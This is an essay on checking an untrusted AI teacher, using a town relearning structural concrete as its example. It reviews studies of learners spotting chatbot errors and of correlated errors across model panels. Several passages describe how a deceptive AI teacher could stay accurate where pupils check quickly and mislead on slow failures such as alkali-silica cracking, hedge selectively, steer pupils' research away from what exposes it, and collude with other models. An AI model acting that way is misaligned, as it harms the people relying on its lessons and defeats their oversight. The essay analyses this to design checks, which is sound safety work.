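# Checking what an untrusted AI teaches, by comparing models and testing lessons in practice

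## What does it mean to check an AI teacher you do not trust?

Checking an AI teacher means finding out whether its lessons are true, complete and safe to act on. This is fairly easy for someone who already has the skill, but much harder for a pupil who needs the lessons because nobody nearby has it any more. It is harder still if the pupil has no good reason to trust the teacher. Here, an *untrusted teacher* is an AI system whose lessons may be wrong by mistake, by bias or on purpose, and whose pupil cannot rule out any of the three. A teacher can be untrusted in this sense without any proof of bad intent.

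People could come to depend on an AI teacher they do not trust in a fairly ordinary way. A trade hands its routine work to AI systems, its practitioners retire or get rusty, and then something gives everyone cause to doubt the systems. People would like the skill back, but their books hold only part of it. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, skill that its holders use but have not put into words, and often cannot. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge that scientists pass on by personal contact and that has not so far been conveyed by formulas, diagrams or instructions.

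Tacit knowledge is lost when the last people who hold it are gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who started again would be partly reinventing the bomb, not simply copying it. *AI Debris* (2026) similarly argues that when an organisation drops an AI system, this does not restore the human capacity the system displaced.

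An organisation can lose its checking skill without anyone being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has an automated checker and can also pay to maintain its staff's checking skill. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less of that skill. In the paper's illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent at the moment it fails. With the poorest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These figures come from a model, not from measurements, but the mechanism is believable. Retraining is also slow. If new training takes four periods to take effect and a tenth of existing skill is lost in each period, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout has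 to start with 1.372 units. People who start with almost no skill have no such reserve, and will depend on the teacher for as long as they take to learn.

### How good is the evidence that skill fades?

Direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI is thin so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. This let the researchers compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with unassisted examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from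 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Six points in three months is a large drop for people with decades of practice, and it has other possible causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres took in more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, assisted and unassisted, nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this confounder. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but an observational study cannot adjust for everything that changed that winter.

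A later Norwegian trial found no lasting damage. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had the tool and 30.0 percent after it was removed. The measure is cruder than the Polish one, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish dip may be real but temporary.

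The colonoscopy work supports only the claim that unaided performance may dip within months of people getting used to an AI aid. It does not show a whole profession losing its skills, so the complete loss in the example that follows is an extrapolation.

### A town that wants to make concrete

Suppose a town wants to relearn how to make structural concrete, the kind that holds up floors and bridges. AI systems have run its mixing plant for decades, the last engineer who could do the work has died, and the town no longer trusts the systems. It can still ask them for lessons, and it has a few textbooks, a quarry and a machine for crushing samples.

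Concrete is a good example because its faults appear at very different times. Workability, meaning how easily the wet mix flows into the mould and around the steel, is apparent at once. Strength takes longer, and engineers conventionally measure it at about 28 days. According to NIST (2013), the US standards institute, the alkali-silica reaction (ASR) occurs when alkalis in the cement react with certain forms of silica in the sand and gravel and, if there is moisture, form a gel that swells and can crack the concrete. This can take years, and early tests can miss it. The American highway research programme NCHRP records mixtures that passed both a 14-day and a two-year test and then cracked in outdoor blocks.

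### Why might a lesson be wrong?

Suppose the town's lessons never mention reactive gravel.

The teacher may not know about the alkali-silica reaction. The foreword to the US Federal Highway Administration's *A Novel Approach for the Assessment of ASR Susceptibility of Concrete Mixtures* (2021) dates the discovery of the reaction to 1940, so an honest engineer teaching in 1935 would have left it out too. Honest error is the easiest kind to deal with, because it stays the same whether or not anyone is checking for it. Random spot checks will find a fair share of it, as will a second source that learned the subject elsewhere or, given time, ordinary practice.

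Training may also have biased the teacher. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe two ways this happens to models that learn from scientific publications. Journals prefer successes, so failures are missing from the record the model learns from. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that human raters like, which pulls it towards what the raters already believe. The missing failures matter because a model can learn from them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model that had learned from unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did.

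They also cite a result by Cloud and colleagues, in which one model learned only from number sequences that another model had generated and still picked up that model's systematic tendency. The tendency was not visible in any single sequence. People do not learn from number strings this way, so the same effect should not be expected in a classroom, but an inspector who checks lessons one at a time can still miss a bias that exists only as a pattern across many of them. To catch this sort of error, the town needs to examine many lessons together and use evidence from outside the texts that the models learned from, such as measurements, old site records and standing buildings. Asking other models helps less if they learned from much the same texts. How much less depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they go wrong on the same questions.

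The remaining possibility is that the teacher knows about reactive gravel and keeps quiet. A deceptive teacher can choose where its lesson fails. It would be accurate about workability and 28-day strength, which the town will see for itself, and mislead the town about something that causes cracks only after ten years. Checking the easy things would then only make the teacher look reliable. Catching deception requires checks that the teacher cannot foresee, an auditor that does not share its aims, and the patience to wait for slow outcomes.

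The course reads the same, word for word, in all three cases. Human experts leave similarly ambiguous gaps. Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact, and one of them, "concealed knowledge", covers both the tricks of the trade that a scientist keeps secret and those that a journal had no room to print. A reader who lacks the trick cannot tell which happened. The town therefore cannot identify the cause before choosing a check, so it has to run the checks needed for every cause it cannot rule out.

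### Why is a course harder to check than an answer?

The town can check a single claim, such as whether a particular beam will carry five tonnes, by loading the beam. A course is harder to check because it contains thousands of claims and the pupils act on all of them together. Even if every sentence in the course is true, pupils who learn from it could still build a bridge that collapses.

Besides leaving out the gravel, a course can mislead through the order of its lessons. Suppose lesson 3 has the pupils add water when the mix is too stiff, which does make it flow, and lesson 40 explains that extra water weakens concrete. Pupils who mix concrete between those lessons will have picked up a bad habit and may have built a weak staircase. The course may also spend ten evenings on strength and one line on the choice of gravel, which gives the pupils a false idea of what to worry about. A fact-checker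 working sentence by sentence would pass all of this. To object, the checker needs to know roughly what a proper course contains, which is part of the knowledge the town has lost.

Tacit knowledge makes the gaps worse, even with a willing teacher. Collins describes a problem he calls "mismatched salience". A new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter. The expert does not realise the newcomer needs to hear about some of them, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Two people can fix this by watching each other work, but a model that learned the trade from documents may never have had the missing knowledge. Bisht and colleagues give laboratory examples, such as published protocols that work only with adjustments nobody wrote down.

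A teacher also shapes the standards the pupil will later use to judge the teaching. Of all the parts of teaching, this one worries me least in a human teacher and most in an untrusted AI, so it would be odd to leave it to chance.

If the AI's lessons describe a web of fine cracks in concrete as a harmless effect of drying, inspectors trained on them will miss alkali-silica reaction on their own bridges and pass the structures as sound. Experiments are needed to show whether learners notice such errors unaided, but doing so is clearly difficult because they learned how to judge cracks from the same AI.

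The sapphire case that gave Collins his title shows this happening between people. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an unusually long time, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West got above about 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team exchanged visits with the Russians and still failed to get a high value, but came away believing the Russian result. One of the Russians left them a crystal, and they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it up, without success. He then wrote that the crystal was not as good as he had told them, but they went on trusting him. In June 1999 they finally got a high value with him in the laboratory, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

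Their trust had some basis. The team's leader recalled that when the visitor predicted a change would make things worse, it did. Still, a test failed, the visitor explained the failure away, and the team accepted his explanation because of what they had seen of his work at the bench. If an untrusted teacher explains away a failed test, the pupils ought to be suspicious.

### Facts, procedures, explanations and standards

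How far the town can test a course depends on which part of it is under test.

Facts are the most direct thing to check. If a lesson gives the alkali content of a cement, a laboratory can measure it. But this checks only one fact at a time, and it doesn't show whether the teacher picked the right facts to mention.

Procedures call for an *outcome test*, which compares what happens when the learner applies a lesson with what the lesson said would happen. The pupils mix the concrete as instructed, wait 28 days and crush it. Some outcome tests give stronger evidence than others. Collins notes that clumsy work on sapphire tends to produce falsely low readings and hardly ever falsely high ones, so a high reading is strong evidence. Crushing tests are similar, since a badly made sample is usually weak. But a slab that will fail from the alkali-silica reaction looks fine for years, so its early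 appearance is weak evidence that it is sound. Even a fair pass shows only that the procedure worked with the gravel, cement and weather of that day.

Pupils can test an explanation indirectly by finding a case where it and a rival explanation predict different things. Suppose the teacher claims that extra water weakens concrete by washing cement out of the mould. The pupils can cast a wet mix in a sealed mould, where nothing can wash out. The concrete still comes out weak, because the surplus water leaves pores behind, so the teacher's explanation is wrong. Such tests are worth the effort because people rely on explanations when the quarry changes or a frost arrives and the procedure no longer fits.

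Standards of quality are the hardest to check. A rule such as "accept any batch that reaches this strength at 28 days" includes a prediction that such batches will hold up, which the town can test only by waiting to see whether the accepted concrete lasts. It also includes a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, which no experiment can settle. The town can at least write down its own requirements before the course begins, such as how long the bridge must last and what load it must carry, so that the teacher doesn't set those too.

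The town can check the teacher in three ways. It can put the same questions to several independently trained models, usually from different developers, and look for disagreement. It can have a trusted weaker model audit the course material. This model is less capable than the teacher, but people have good reason to think it will not deceive them. Finally, the town can run outcome tests on the skill itself by pouring the concrete, loading it, leaving it out in the rain and comparing the result with the lessons' predictions.

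## Can a learner tell from the lessons alone that something is wrong?

Experiments with ordinary chatbots suggest that the town's pupils would miss most errors in their lessons, at least in a subject that is new to them, even though they are sensible adults who have a few textbooks and already distrust the teacher. If they could spot the errors themselves, they would save much of the effort of comparing models, auditing a course and testing concrete. All three checks take time, and the first two need AI systems other than the teacher.

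### Planted errors in a statistics course

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors in what it taught. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, gives the details. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an ordinary online course. They could ask the chatbot for help and check what it said against an online textbook and search engines. Each chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

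On average, a learner had about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for a group that encountered none.

A learner who reports no error may still have noticed one. But if most learners had noticed the errors and looked up the right answers, their scores would not have fallen by more than half. A better reason for caution is that Li and colleagues call the setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups purely at random. Differences between the people in each group could therefore explain some of the gap, though such a large gap would be hard to explain that way. The undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability. A pupil who keeps failing with a wrong formula may well conclude that she is bad at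 statistics.

Even with a textbook open beside them, some participants checked an answer only when it clashed with something they already knew. This is a reasonable habit for an expert, but a beginner knows very little that a wrong answer could clash with. Others didn't check because they assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and Li points out that chatbots sound eloquent and confident. The participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often.

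People with less experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report the errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who started out knowing less statistics. The reasons given by Stevens News do not explain why women's scores fell more than men's. The effect of prior knowledge ought to worry the town most, because nearly everyone there is a beginner.

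A whole class might do better than one pupil, though by less than a simple calculation suggests. If 20 pupils each had an independent 15 percent chance of reporting a given error, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 percent. But the 15 percent is an average over different errors and different people. If nobody in the class has heard of reactive gravel, each pupil's chance of noticing that the course leaves it out is close to zero, and the whole class's chance is still small. Someone also has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. Even so, the town should keep a shared list of complaints, because it takes almost no effort.

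### Can pupils learn from a teacher who is often wrong?

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a trial with much more encouraging results. They preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data, and randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Everyone worked on twelve maths problems. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, another got feedback with errors in half the cases, a third got feedback with errors every time, and the last got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and their learning gain was how much they improved.

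In a study by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who got accurate feedback improved significantly, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. The researchers report no such gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

Their explanation is that people in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the maths. Some of the results fit this explanation. The always-wrong group took significantly longer and was more confused than the group with no feedback, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors.

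Learners who knew more maths beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect of the feedback on learning. This result is harder to explain if people learned because they noticed the errors, since those who noticed more should then have learned more. The explanation could still be right, because people who start with higher scores have less room to improve. A simpler possibility is that feedback with an error in it can still be useful, since a worked solution that gets the arithmetic wrong may show the right method. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give another group accurate feedback and have them spend just as long on it.

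The trial provides too little evidence to conclude that learners find it harder to distrust a source that is wrong half the time than one that is always wrong. This comparison matters because an untrusted teacher would be right far more than half the time. With 252 people in four groups, there were only about 63 in each, and a significant gain in one group and none in another does not show that the two groups differ. The abstract is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback, so no conclusion should be based on those ratings. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but a later sentence states that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

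A physics trial also found that people can learn from a fallible AI. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, recruited 165 undergraduates and told them to treat an AI as a peer that could get up to 40 percent of questions wrong. The warning was roughly accurate, because the model, GPT-4o, got 59 percent of the pre-test right. Students who discussed their own mistakes with it went from 50.7 to 73.2 percent on a standard test of Newtonian mechanics. A control group that chatted with it about the history of physics went from 51.5 to 62.7 percent.

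Physics graduate students then read all 822 conversations in which students had discussed their mistakes. Nearly 20 percent contained at least one definitely wrong statement, and in 11 percent the AI explained the key concept inaccurately. Students accepted the explanation in 92 percent of conversations, though the graders thought only 6 percent ended with a student accepting a wrong explanation and apparently learning the concept incorrectly. The quality of the AI's explanation had no statistically detectable effect on whether the student got the matching question right afterwards. Weijers and colleagues suggest that the students learned mainly by thinking a problem through and discussing it. This is encouraging, but it also means that students may not have learned much from the explanations.

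These students had help that the town's pupils would lack. They were about halfway through a university physics course, and the researchers had already used an answer key to show them which of their answers were wrong. The AI only had to get them to think again. They were tested straight afterwards, so we don't know how much they retained, and all of them were warned, so we don't know whether the warning helped. The subjects and errors in these trials differ too much from those in Li's for a strict comparison. But the results suggest that pupils can cope with a fairly bad teacher if they have another way to find out which answers are right, which the town's pupils mostly don't.

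### Warnings, hedging and shorter answers

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning about AI mistakes on seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo in the autumn of 2025. The pupils practised equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. The researchers randomly chose twelve pupils in each of seven classes and told them that Maddox could make mistakes. They told the rest only to read his messages carefully. In fact, Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance.

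Among the 252 pupils, those warned that Maddox might be wrong asked Maddox for 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 for the others. Their error rate and the time they took did not differ significantly. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils more careful, or just less sure of themselves. The tutor made no errors, so the trial could not show whether a warning helps anyone catch one. Cancelled classes also left too few post-tests to measure learning.

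Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, changed how the chatbot answered instead. When it gave shorter answers, learners got better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not turn to other resources more often. When it expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. This is unsurprising, because a chatbot that is always unsure gives no clue about which answers to doubt, so some learners will discount the good ones along with the bad.

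Shorter answers still seem worth having. Hedging is less useful to the town, because an untrusted teacher can choose where to hedge. It could sound doubtful about the amount of cement, where it is right, and certain that any clean gravel will do, where it is wrong.

Pupils also have to stay alert for long stretches in which nothing is wrong. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, the supervising tutors found factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, an AI model for tutoring. One was a mistake about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, which the tutor corrected. School maths is very well documented, so the error rate may be much higher in a specialised trade. Still, with one error in about 720 messages, it is hard to imagine a pupil staying suspicious. Newer models make it harder to stay alert. When Weijers and colleagues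 gave their physics questions to o3, a later model, it got 83 percent right.

Questioning the teacher again does not help much either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' own accounts, reports that when they challenge a wrong answer, the model sometimes repeats the error and sometimes apologises and changes its answer. When it changes its answer, the student cannot tell whether it has corrected the mistake or is just agreeing with them. The students mostly complained of invented citations and facts, but the paper warns that these may only be the errors they could detect.

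A learner may sometimes give way to a teacher that is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose exercise was to repair faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot responded that the code had no fault and there was nothing to solve, and the student closed the session. This is only one case, and the student may just have been fed up. But a learner who believed the chatbot would have discarded the exercise, the only thing available that could have shown the chatbot was wrong.

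### Does it help to look things up?

The people in these studies were mostly trying to learn, and checking was secondary. People whose whole task is to check an AI's answer might do better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, which the researchers described as right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a last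 estimate. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them evaluate its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. The participants finished at 74 percent without the research suggestions and 73 percent with them, so they could have done just as well by copying GPT-4's answers.

After their research, the participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. The research was of some use, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their written comments show that several had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as confirmation. That reasoning is sound for someone who knows where a contradiction would turn up, but a beginner in the law of evidence can read for 20 minutes without coming across the rule that matters. Pupils in the town could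 likewise read about gravel for an evening, find nothing against the teacher's advice and become more sure of it.

The suggested questions were not much help either. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39 percent of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 was presumably not trying to mislead anyone, whereas a deceptive teacher would avoid suggesting that its pupils look up anything that exposes it.

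In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, which had more hopeful results, people working with a model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, people who ended up with a wrong answer had taken more turns in the conversation than people who ended up right, 5.60 on average against 4.52. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the difference also fits a simple strategy in which people answer what they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. That strategy beats the model only when people know answers that the model gets wrong, so it would do little for the town's pupils, who are there because they don't know the answers.

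Having people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it showed some promise. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports another experiment in which half of the 192 participants did this. They were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but had no overall advantage. A learner can easily ask the teacher to argue against its own lesson. This may turn up something useful if the teacher is honest, but a deceptive teacher can make a weak case on purpose.

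Even a diligent search can mislead people. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites one study in which people who looked up related information judged headlines more accurately, but also cites work showing that searches can return common misinformation or results that suit the searcher's existing beliefs. If AI systems have written most of what the town's search engine finds, a learner who looks something up may just find what the AI teacher would have said.

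It might help to give the question to someone who has not seen the teacher's answer. In Recchia's main experiment, every participant saw the answer before starting their research, so the experiment did not test whether people who hadn't seen it would do better. Recchia and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple methods on non-experts, so their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as an extended debate between models, or about expert judges.

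### Planted errors are not deception

None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive its pupils. Li's team planted its errors, and the errors in the other studies were models' own mistakes. A planted error stays where the researchers put it, but a deceptive teacher could find out what a pupil already knows, put the false lesson outside that knowledge, and have an explanation ready when the pupil got suspicious.

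The 15 percent is therefore probably higher than the rate at which pupils would catch a deceptive teacher. The town's pupils would start out suspicious, which might help, since the less trusting learners in Li's study did better, but they would need more than suspicion to work out which lesson to doubt.

### Judging the teacher instead of the lesson

Pupils who can't judge a lesson may still be able to judge whoever is giving it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of several rival experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad approaches, in which the novice either tries to settle the question personally or assesses how reliable the experts are. Goldman chose to assess the experts, because their training gives them an advantage on the question itself that a novice can't match. Recchia's freelancers tried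 to settle the questions themselves and did no better than the model.

Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- the opinion of people qualified to judge experts, including the credentials they award
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

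He had human experts in mind. In the town, every available expert is an AI, and the pupils got much of their idea of good work from one of them.

A novice who can't follow a dispute between human experts can still notice that one answers objections while the other dodges them, which is at least some evidence of who knows more. This evidence is much weaker with a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, whether or not the answer is any good. Contradictions are still worth looking for, since even a pupil who has never touched cement can see that lessons 3 and 40 contradict each other about adding water. But a course with no contradictions may still be wrong throughout.

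It is easy to overrate agreement even among human experts, and Goldman argued against trusting a view simply because more experts hold it. Ten followers who repeat what their teacher told them add very little evidence beyond the teacher's word, and ten copies of one AI model add even less. Independently trained models are a better source, but how much better depends on how correlated their errors are and whether they collude.

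The opinion of qualified judges is harder to get. Goldman calls knowing who is an expert in a field "meta-expertise", and the people who had it for concrete died with the trade. If they left exam papers behind, the town could give the AI an engineering exam from before the systems took over and mark it with the examiners' own scheme. A pass would show that the AI could produce the right answers, but a deceptive teacher would also pass and then give a different lesson. The town could ask another AI to vouch for the teacher, but it would need some reason to trust that AI, which is why a trusted weaker model is used as the auditor.

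Evidence about interests is still partly useful when the teacher is an AI. Just as people ask who is paying a human expert, the town can ask who built the teacher, what they wanted from it and who gains if the town never manages without it. A clear conflict of interest is a good reason for doubt, but the lack of one is not very reassuring, because training can leave a model with biases that nobody intended and nobody has noticed.

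It also matters what people mean by trustworthy. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which children built their own chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does what someone built it to do. This reasoning has some merit, but it doesn't help a pupil who doesn't know what the AI teacher's builders intended.

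The track record is the most useful check for a novice, who can read some results without knowing the field. If the teacher said that a batch would reach a certain strength in 28 days, anyone can compare that figure with the reading from the crushing machine. However, a record is evidence only about the kind of claim it contains, so a hundred good predictions of strength are not evidence about slow cracking. The pupils also have to record the results properly, which is difficult if the teacher has taught them to ignore certain cracks.

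### Cognitive islands

In some subjects a novice can't judge the track record at all. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field where only experts can recognise other experts a *cognitive island*. Car repair is not one, because the customer can tell whether the car starts. Lojban comes much closer, because someone who doesn't read it has no direct way to tell a good translator from a confident fraud.

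On an island, a small mistake at the start can grow. Pupils use their idea of good work to choose a teacher, who then shapes that idea. If the idea is slightly wrong to begin with, they will tend to prefer a teacher who shares the mistake, and will learn to judge the next teacher by it. This doesn't feel wrong to them, because they keep improving by their own standards. Being careful doesn't protect them, because they direct that care at what they have learned to value.

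The most important reply to this is that few subjects are completely cut off from what learners can check for themselves. Anyone can see whether wet concrete flows and whether a beam holds, so the town can judge a good part of the course without help. The choice of gravel is harder to judge, and for that the pupils need a test of outcomes that they can read without relying on the teacher's standards. Even a translator can be roughly tested this way. The town can have one translator put a letter into Lojban, ask another to translate it back, and compare the result with the original. This works only if the two translators have not agreed on the result beforehand.

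Pupils are also rarely complete beginners. Li suggests introducing the chatbot only once students have the basics of a concept. For the town, this would mean starting with the textbooks and whatever the older bricklayers remember. Steinbach's results give Li's suggestion some support, since the learners who knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking for information with a chatbot, those who rated themselves as more familiar with the subject were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The town should therefore test its pupils before the course rather than just ask them how much they know.

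Prior knowledge protects a learner only in the subjects it covers. A textbook from before 1940 can't mention the alkali-silica reaction, which cracks concrete made with certain kinds of gravel, so a pupil who knows the book by heart is no safer from bad advice about which gravel to use.

Knowledge of neighbouring subjects may fill some of these gaps. A chemist who has never mixed concrete can still ask what the alkalis in cement do to silica in the gravel. To hide the problem from her, the teacher would have to give a false account of the chemistry too, which she can check in her own books and laboratory. None of the experiments above tested this, but it seems a good reason to have the town's chemist, geologist and oldest bricklayer sit in on the lessons, even if none of them plans to make concrete.

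*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* would give up Goldman's problem rather than try to solve it. The town could take that as practical advice and start mixing concrete before it decides whether the teacher is honest. It can follow the lessons for garden walls and paving, where a bad batch wastes a weekend's work, and leave the bridge until it has evidence from outside the course.

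## How much does agreement among independently trained models prove?

The town can get its first evidence from outside the course in an afternoon by asking other AI models. If models from several developers give the same advice about gravel as the teacher, that is some reason to believe it, but a weaker one than it looks, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models give answers that can't both be true, at least one of them is wrong.

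### Asking each model separately

Suppose a lesson claims that any clean, hard gravel is suitable for structural concrete. The town opens a fresh session with each of several independently trained models and puts the same question to all of them. No model sees the lesson or another model's answer, since a model that has seen an answer may simply go along with it. (Having a model review the lesson itself is a different check, with problems of its own.)

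The question should be open-ended. "Will any clean, hard gravel do?" allows only two answers and hints at one of them. A better question is what problems gravel could cause in concrete over 30 years, and how anyone could detect them before pouring.

Someone then has to compare the answers. This is easy with numbers but harder with procedures, which can be worded differently yet amount to the same thing, or look alike yet differ in a crucial step. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) avoided this problem for computer programs by running them on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour instead of their text. When all of a panel's programs behaved identically, they passed further tests 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent when the panel split. The town could similarly ask each model to predict how a particular mix will perform, such as how strong it will be at 28 days and how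 much it will swell in a wet year, and compare the predictions.

Where the models' answers differ, the town should run a test rather than take a vote. If only one model in five mentions a reaction between the cement and certain gravels, a majority vote would discard the warning. Testing a sample of gravel costs far less than replacing a bridge, so a single mention of a hazard should be enough to justify a test. Swedish State Railways used a similarly cautious rule for traffic control around Gothenburg. It ran two separately written programs, and the signals turned red whenever their results differed (Knight and Leveson, 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*).

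### When does agreement count as evidence?

Suppose that before asking anyone, the town thinks the lesson's claim about gravel is four times as likely to be true as false. It then asks three models, and all support the claim. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely all three would be to support the claim if it were true, and how likely they would be to support it if it were false.

Suppose the three models would all support a true claim 70 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. Their agreement is then 14 times as likely if the claim is true, and it raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 to 56 to 1. But if all three learned about gravel from books that leave out the alkali-silica reaction, they might all support the claim 60 percent of the time even if it were false. Their agreement would then barely raise the odds, to about 4.7 to 1, though the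 town would see the same three answers in both cases.

Agreement is therefore evidence for a claim only to the extent that the models would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. If models made their mistakes independently, they would nearly always disagree about a false claim. Three models that are each wrong one time in five would all be wrong only 8 times in 1,000. So the town needs to know how independent real models' mistakes are.

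### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

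Kohli measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. It averaged 0.391 across all pairs. One can convert this average into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters who would provide as much information as the panel.

The conversion comes from survey statistics. If each model's errors have variance v and any two models have error correlation r, then the average of k models has variance (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r). The average of n independent models has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

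n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff approaches 1/r as k grows, and 1/r here is about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, likewise found that 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by this measure on three tasks of this type.

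The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. For six of the nine models, dropping just that one made the vote slightly more accurate. On two similar sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the town has no answer key, so it can't tell which model is best, and this weakens the case against panels.

Unanimous answers were more reliable than split ones. Kohli's nine models all chose the same label on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time. Still, the models were wrong on 1 in 11 unanimous items, whereas nine equally accurate models with independent errors would be wrong on about 1 in 5,000.

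Ambiguous items may account for some of those errors, but they don't explain most of the effect. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people also disagree. If 55 of the 100 annotators chose one label and 45 chose another, a model that sides with the 45 hasn't clearly made a mistake. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a set of questions in which the model picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, it was worth 1.99.

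An effective size of two measures how much information is lost because the nine models' errors overlap. It doesn't mean that any two of the models could replace the nine, and it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out about a similar panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

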